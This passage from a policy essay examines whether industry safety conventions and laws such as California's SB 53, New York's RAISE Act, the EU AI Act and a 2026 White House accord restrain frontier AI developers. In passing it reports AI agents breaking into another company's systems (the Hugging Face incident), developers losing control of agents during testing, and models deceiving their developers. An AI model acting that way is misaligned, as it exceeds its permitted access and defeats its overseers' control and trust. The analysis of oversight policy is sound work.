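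Rees considered INPO highly successful, and emergency reactor shutdowns did become much rarer during the 1980s. But the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the drop can't be credited to INPO alone. Mutual inspection also doesn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole that INPO and the NRC had both missed, where acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid.

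### What the surviving customs had in common

| Custom | Who had to hold back? | Who could see a breach? | Did a breach endanger the others? | Regulator in the background | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help for hostile bidders | A few leading banks | Everyone | No | SEC, tolerant | Collapsed |
| No broadcast liquor advertisements | The large distillers | Everyone | Slightly | FCC, with power only over stations | Collapsed |
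| Crawlers obey robots.txt | Anyone with a crawler | Websites that check their records | Slightly | None | Partly eroded |
| No heritable gene editing | Any capable laboratory | Insiders, until someone announced a birth | Yes, through the field's reputation | Health ministries and courts | Survived |
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 firms | Few people | Yes, after a serious accident | None that enforced the codes | Members did no better |
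| INPO's standards | About 55 companies | INPO and other operators | Yes, after a serious accident | NRC, able to close plants | Survived |

The bankers' and distillers' customs collapsed even though each industry had few firms and breaches were easy to see, two conditions that help sustain restraint in a repeated game. Visibility may even have sped up the collapse, because competitors could see that a hostile bid or a television advertisement was profitable and had gone unpunished. Visibility protects a custom only if the people who see a breach want to punish it and can.

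Shared harm seems to matter more. Morgan Stanley's breach created business that other banks could also win, while a careless nuclear operator could have ruined the whole industry. But Responsible Care's members also shared a reputation, and that didn't make them improve faster. Fear of sharing the blame can persuade firms to set up a programme, but each is still tempted to leave the work to the others. The two customs that survived a breach also had the backing of governments that could close a plant or imprison a scientist.

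Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. INPO also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because most electricity companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies and could teach each other how to run a reactor without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, so each has a reason to keep secret any safety method that also makes its model more useful.

Otherwise, frontier developers resemble the nuclear operators more than the bankers. There are few of them, and a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on them all. METR's staff inside Anthropic do work somewhat like an INPO inspection, but METR can't raise a developer's insurance premiums or call in a regulator with the power to shut the developer down.

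### Why collapses are easier to find

Famous cases make customs look more fragile than they are. Suppose firms break 100 customs, and 20 collapse while 80 survive. If writers record half the collapses but only one in twenty survivals, readers will find 10 collapses and 4 survivals. They might conclude that a breach destroys a custom 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

Even where a custom eventually collapsed, some firms kept to it well after another firm broke it. Goldman Sachs went on refusing hostile bidders long after Morgan Stanley began accepting them, and the television networks kept liquor advertisements off the air for years after Seagram's breach. Such cases are easy to overlook because few people write about them.

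People may also make the opposite error when a custom weakens slowly, as robots.txt has, and count it as still in force because nobody can say when it ended. A fairer test would start with all the customs an industry had at some date, such as the codes its trade associations published, and follow each one for twenty years. King and Lenox came closest to this, because they chose a programme whose outcome nobody knew and compared its members with the firms that stayed out.

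## Do laws and government pressure bind a developer that refuses the conventions?

Most AI laws are much less strict than the laws that helped restrain nuclear operators and geneticists. In the United States, AI laws require a large developer to publish a safety plan and follow it, but let the developer decide what the plan contains.

### The rules in December 2026

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act starts a year later, so it doesn't bind anyone yet. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

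These laws identify the most advanced models by the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train them. California sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts most duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public database. New York adopted the same thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

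| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on large ones | The same | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and serious incidents | The same, plus a statement of who owns the company | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
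| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Cases under the law | None publicly known | None possible yet | No publicly known fine |

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to about $600 million in Europe. In California, it could be fined up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

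The next table compares the laws with the practices that began as conventions.

| Practice | California, and New York from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | The code asks for one |
| Testing by the developer | Large developers must summarise the tests their framework calls for | Developers of the most advanced models must test them by up-to-date methods |
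| Testing by outsiders | Large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part | The code usually expects it, and the Commission can demand access |
| Staged access | No duty | No general duty |
| System card | Every frontier developer must publish a basic report, and large ones must add risk results | Developers must give regulators technical documents |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Without undue delay |

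The European rules on testing depart furthest from convention. Unlike METR and the British institute, the Commission can require access to a model when it investigates serious risks, and it can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

### Your own speed limit

SB 53 lets each developer set its own limits in a safety framework and fines those that exceed them. The framework must cover ten topics, such as how the developer identifies dangerous abilities and protects its model weights, but the law doesn't define how much danger is too much. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore did not prevent Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to withdraw its promise to pause.

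Both states had considered an outside standard. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the current law as a pared-down successor. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025, but the final RAISE Act follows California's approach. However, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting rules.

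*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) adds that transparency laws produce evidence for better rules later. Both arguments are reasonable, since a testing standard from 2023 would have missed much of what models can do now. But they depend on someone checking what companies report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to do this, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

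The whistleblower protection is also narrow. It covers employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This part of the law does not protect an employee who takes the same concern to METR. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October would probably have had trouble relying on it, whatever they told METR.

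### The first tests of SB 53

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex led to the first public accusation under SB 53, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own framework. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". As far as is publicly known, the attorney general has not brought a case. OpenAI argues that the framework's wording is ambiguous. If that is a valid defence, SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

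The second test was the Hugging Face break-in. California officials decided it was not serious enough for the law to require a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A "critical safety incident" generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can also qualify, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI system could therefore break into another company without the law requiring a report.

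OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request may have been sincere, but a company that has just had to disclose an embarrassing incident also benefits if its rivals have to disclose theirs.

California eventually used older laws against OpenAI. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the competition law. The court orders could matter more than the fines because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

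According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, California learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did, after it opened an investigation and served a subpoena. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major developer has found. The court has not yet decided whether the state's claims are true or whether these laws cover them.

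### Has Washington overridden the states?

No federal law overrides the state laws so far, and Congress would normally have to pass one. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a developer working for the government may be exempt from some of its duties.

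Congress has considered a law stronger than the state laws. By September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would let officials block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

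Twenty advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urged the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding standards and to leave states free to go further. A national rule that officials could enforce against every American developer would probably do more than SB 53 to restrain a norm-breaker. But if Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker duty, the country could rely more on convention than it does now.

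The talks had stalled by 29 September. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat he was negotiating with, told Everett and Gold that the committee would not act before the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

That same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). His objection kept the bill from passing that day, but we can't tell from it how many senators would have voted for the bill.

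### A "morally binding" accord

Also on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it enters computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
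3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and hears from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed it and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither of their companies signed. The accord therefore lacked two major developers from the start, though their absence doesn't mean they reject safety practices in general, since both companies already publish safety frameworks.

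Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no penalties and at first had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for the controls. Stan notes that they only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor without any audit work having been done.

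The accord may still have some legal force. American consumer-protection law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, so a developer that publicly promises an audit and secretly skips it could face a claim. Microsoft and Amazon made no such promise on 29 September, and a new developer can also avoid this risk by not making one.

### Government pressure without an AI law

The administration has restricted developers without an AI statute. In June 2026, it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which may help explain how controls on foreign access could also affect domestic sales. Unlike the 2 June order on voluntary testing, the controls did not depend on Anthropic's consent.

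A government could use the same power against a reckless developer. But a developer that wants to behave well can't prepare for a decision if it has never seen the criteria. Export controls also apply whether or not a company follows the industry's safety conventions, so they give it little reason to follow them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has relied on its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency sought documents on the companies' incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

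Such inquiries can uncover facts that a company would never volunteer, but they may also deter candour. Both companies had published accounts of their own break-ins, which gave investigators something to ask about. If only companies that disclose problems receive subpoenas, companies will have another reason to say little. The FTC could reduce this problem by also questioning developers that have disclosed nothing. Axios reports that people at other AI companies have received demands for testimony too, which is a good sign.

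The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for keeping limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can make it lose defence business.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the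 full court to rehear the case.

The government has a serious argument that an army can't depend on software that its supplier might disable during a war, and that elected officials have a better claim than a chief executive to decide how a country defends itself. But the Pentagon could have bought from someone else without calling Anthropic a risk. The designation shows other developers that they could lose more than the contract in dispute by keeping a restriction, and it rewards rivals willing to drop theirs. In Prisoner's Dilemma terms, the government lowered the payoff for being the only developer to hold back.

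### Do promises lead to laws or delay them?

Peter Wildeford argues for voluntary commitments in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. Some companies try a practice, others copy it, and lawmakers eventually require it once they know it works. In aviation, for example, airlines adopted safety standards that later became the basis of federal rules.

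SB 53 also turned voluntary practice into law. The legislature wrote in the law that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The law makes frameworks compulsory for large developers and lets developers satisfy the reporting duty with a system card, the document they were already publishing. Without those voluntary examples, lawmakers would have had to invent the requirements themselves, and companies could have argued more convincingly that the requirements were impossible to meet.

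Voluntary practices can also become a standard in lawsuits. A company is negligent if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care, and judges and juries often look at what similar companies do when deciding what is reasonable. If a newcomer skips a test that every other developer runs, and its model then causes harm the test would have predicted, the victims have a strong argument that it was negligent. Florida has already brought negligence and product-liability claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

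In such cases, a court can hold a company liable even if it followed industry custom. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court said that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers therefore can't protect a dangerous practice from lawsuits just by all adopting it.

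Negligence law is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. If a company worth $2 billion causes $10 billion of damage, it can pay for at most a fifth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit won't make it as careful as the danger warrants. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, and Wildeford acknowledges that with AI there may be no chance to learn from the first disaster.

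The accord in which the industry promised to police itself can't explain why the bipartisan talks stalled, because Everett and Gold reported the standstill early on 29 September, before anyone signed it. A senator blocked a safety bill the same day, which seems to fit the argument that voluntary commitments relieve the pressure for binding rules, but Cruz was also negotiating a bill of his own. The accord may still make Congress feel less urgency from now on.

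Even when promises lead to laws, the process can be slow. SB 53 took effect about 27 months after Anthropic published the first safety framework, longer than the 21 months Britain took to pass the Parliament Act after the Lords' breach.

I find the argument that promises lead to laws more convincing, with one large reservation. SB 53 enforces each company's own framework, so if competitor clauses or commercial pressure led every developer to promise less, the law would require less too, even if the legislature never amended it. The law makes it harder to break a promise quietly, but it still relies on convention to keep the promises strong.

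### A newcomer that refuses everything

Suppose a new company in San Francisco has raised $5 billion from investors and earned $100 million last year. It uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and sells access to it, but publishes nothing and does not let outsiders test the model.

Under SB 53, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one, because money from investors doesn't count as revenue. It therefore doesn't need a safety framework. It must publish a basic report with its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. The report doesn't have to cover the model's dangers. If the company doesn't publish the report, SB 53's fines don't apply, because they cover only large developers. The attorney general could perhaps sue under the unfair-competition law, which prohibits unlawful business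 practices, but nobody has tested this.

Suppose the company then has $600 million in revenue one year, and the next year releases four models without publishing a framework or any reports. If a court counts one violation for the framework and one for each model, the maximum fine is $5 million, less than 1% of that revenue. From 2027, New York could fine it up to $13 million. The company could afford either fine, though a lawsuit would bring bad publicity and might scare away customers.

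A developer that refuses the conventions could avoid the fines without admitting any outside testers. It would have to publish a framework, however modest, follow it, and disclose that no outsiders had examined its models. The laws would therefore make it observe only the least demanding conventions.

The European Union could do more, because its duties for the most advanced models apply regardless of a developer's revenue. If the company sold its model there, the Commission could demand access to it, fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, and restrict the model's sale. The company could avoid these measures by staying out of Europe, but it would lose a large market.

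Suppose the company is in a country with no similar law and posts its model's weights online for anyone to download. SB 53 counts this as releasing the model, and its definition of a developer doesn't exclude foreign companies. But California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States. European law also applies to models from abroad and doesn't exempt open models from its strictest duties, but the Commission would face the same problem.

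The developer's model might not reach the laws' thresholds for training operations. Engineers estimate these operations by multiplying a model's active parameters by the number of text fragments it learned from, and then by six. For DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's. Newer open models may well use more, and the European Commission can apply its strictest duties to a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. California's law has no such provision, so a developer that trains efficiently could produce a dangerous model without legally counting as a frontier developer there.

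Governments have some influence over foreign developers through trade. In January 2025, the United States put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on an export blacklist that restricted its access to American technology. The blacklist may have delayed the company, but twenty months later anyone could download the weights of its GLM-5.3, a model comparable to Mythos Preview.

American and European officials could still press websites to remove the model's files, or could forbid local companies to use it, but these measures would only make the model less convenient to obtain. Only the developer's own government is well placed to act before release, and it may see a powerful open model as a national achievement.
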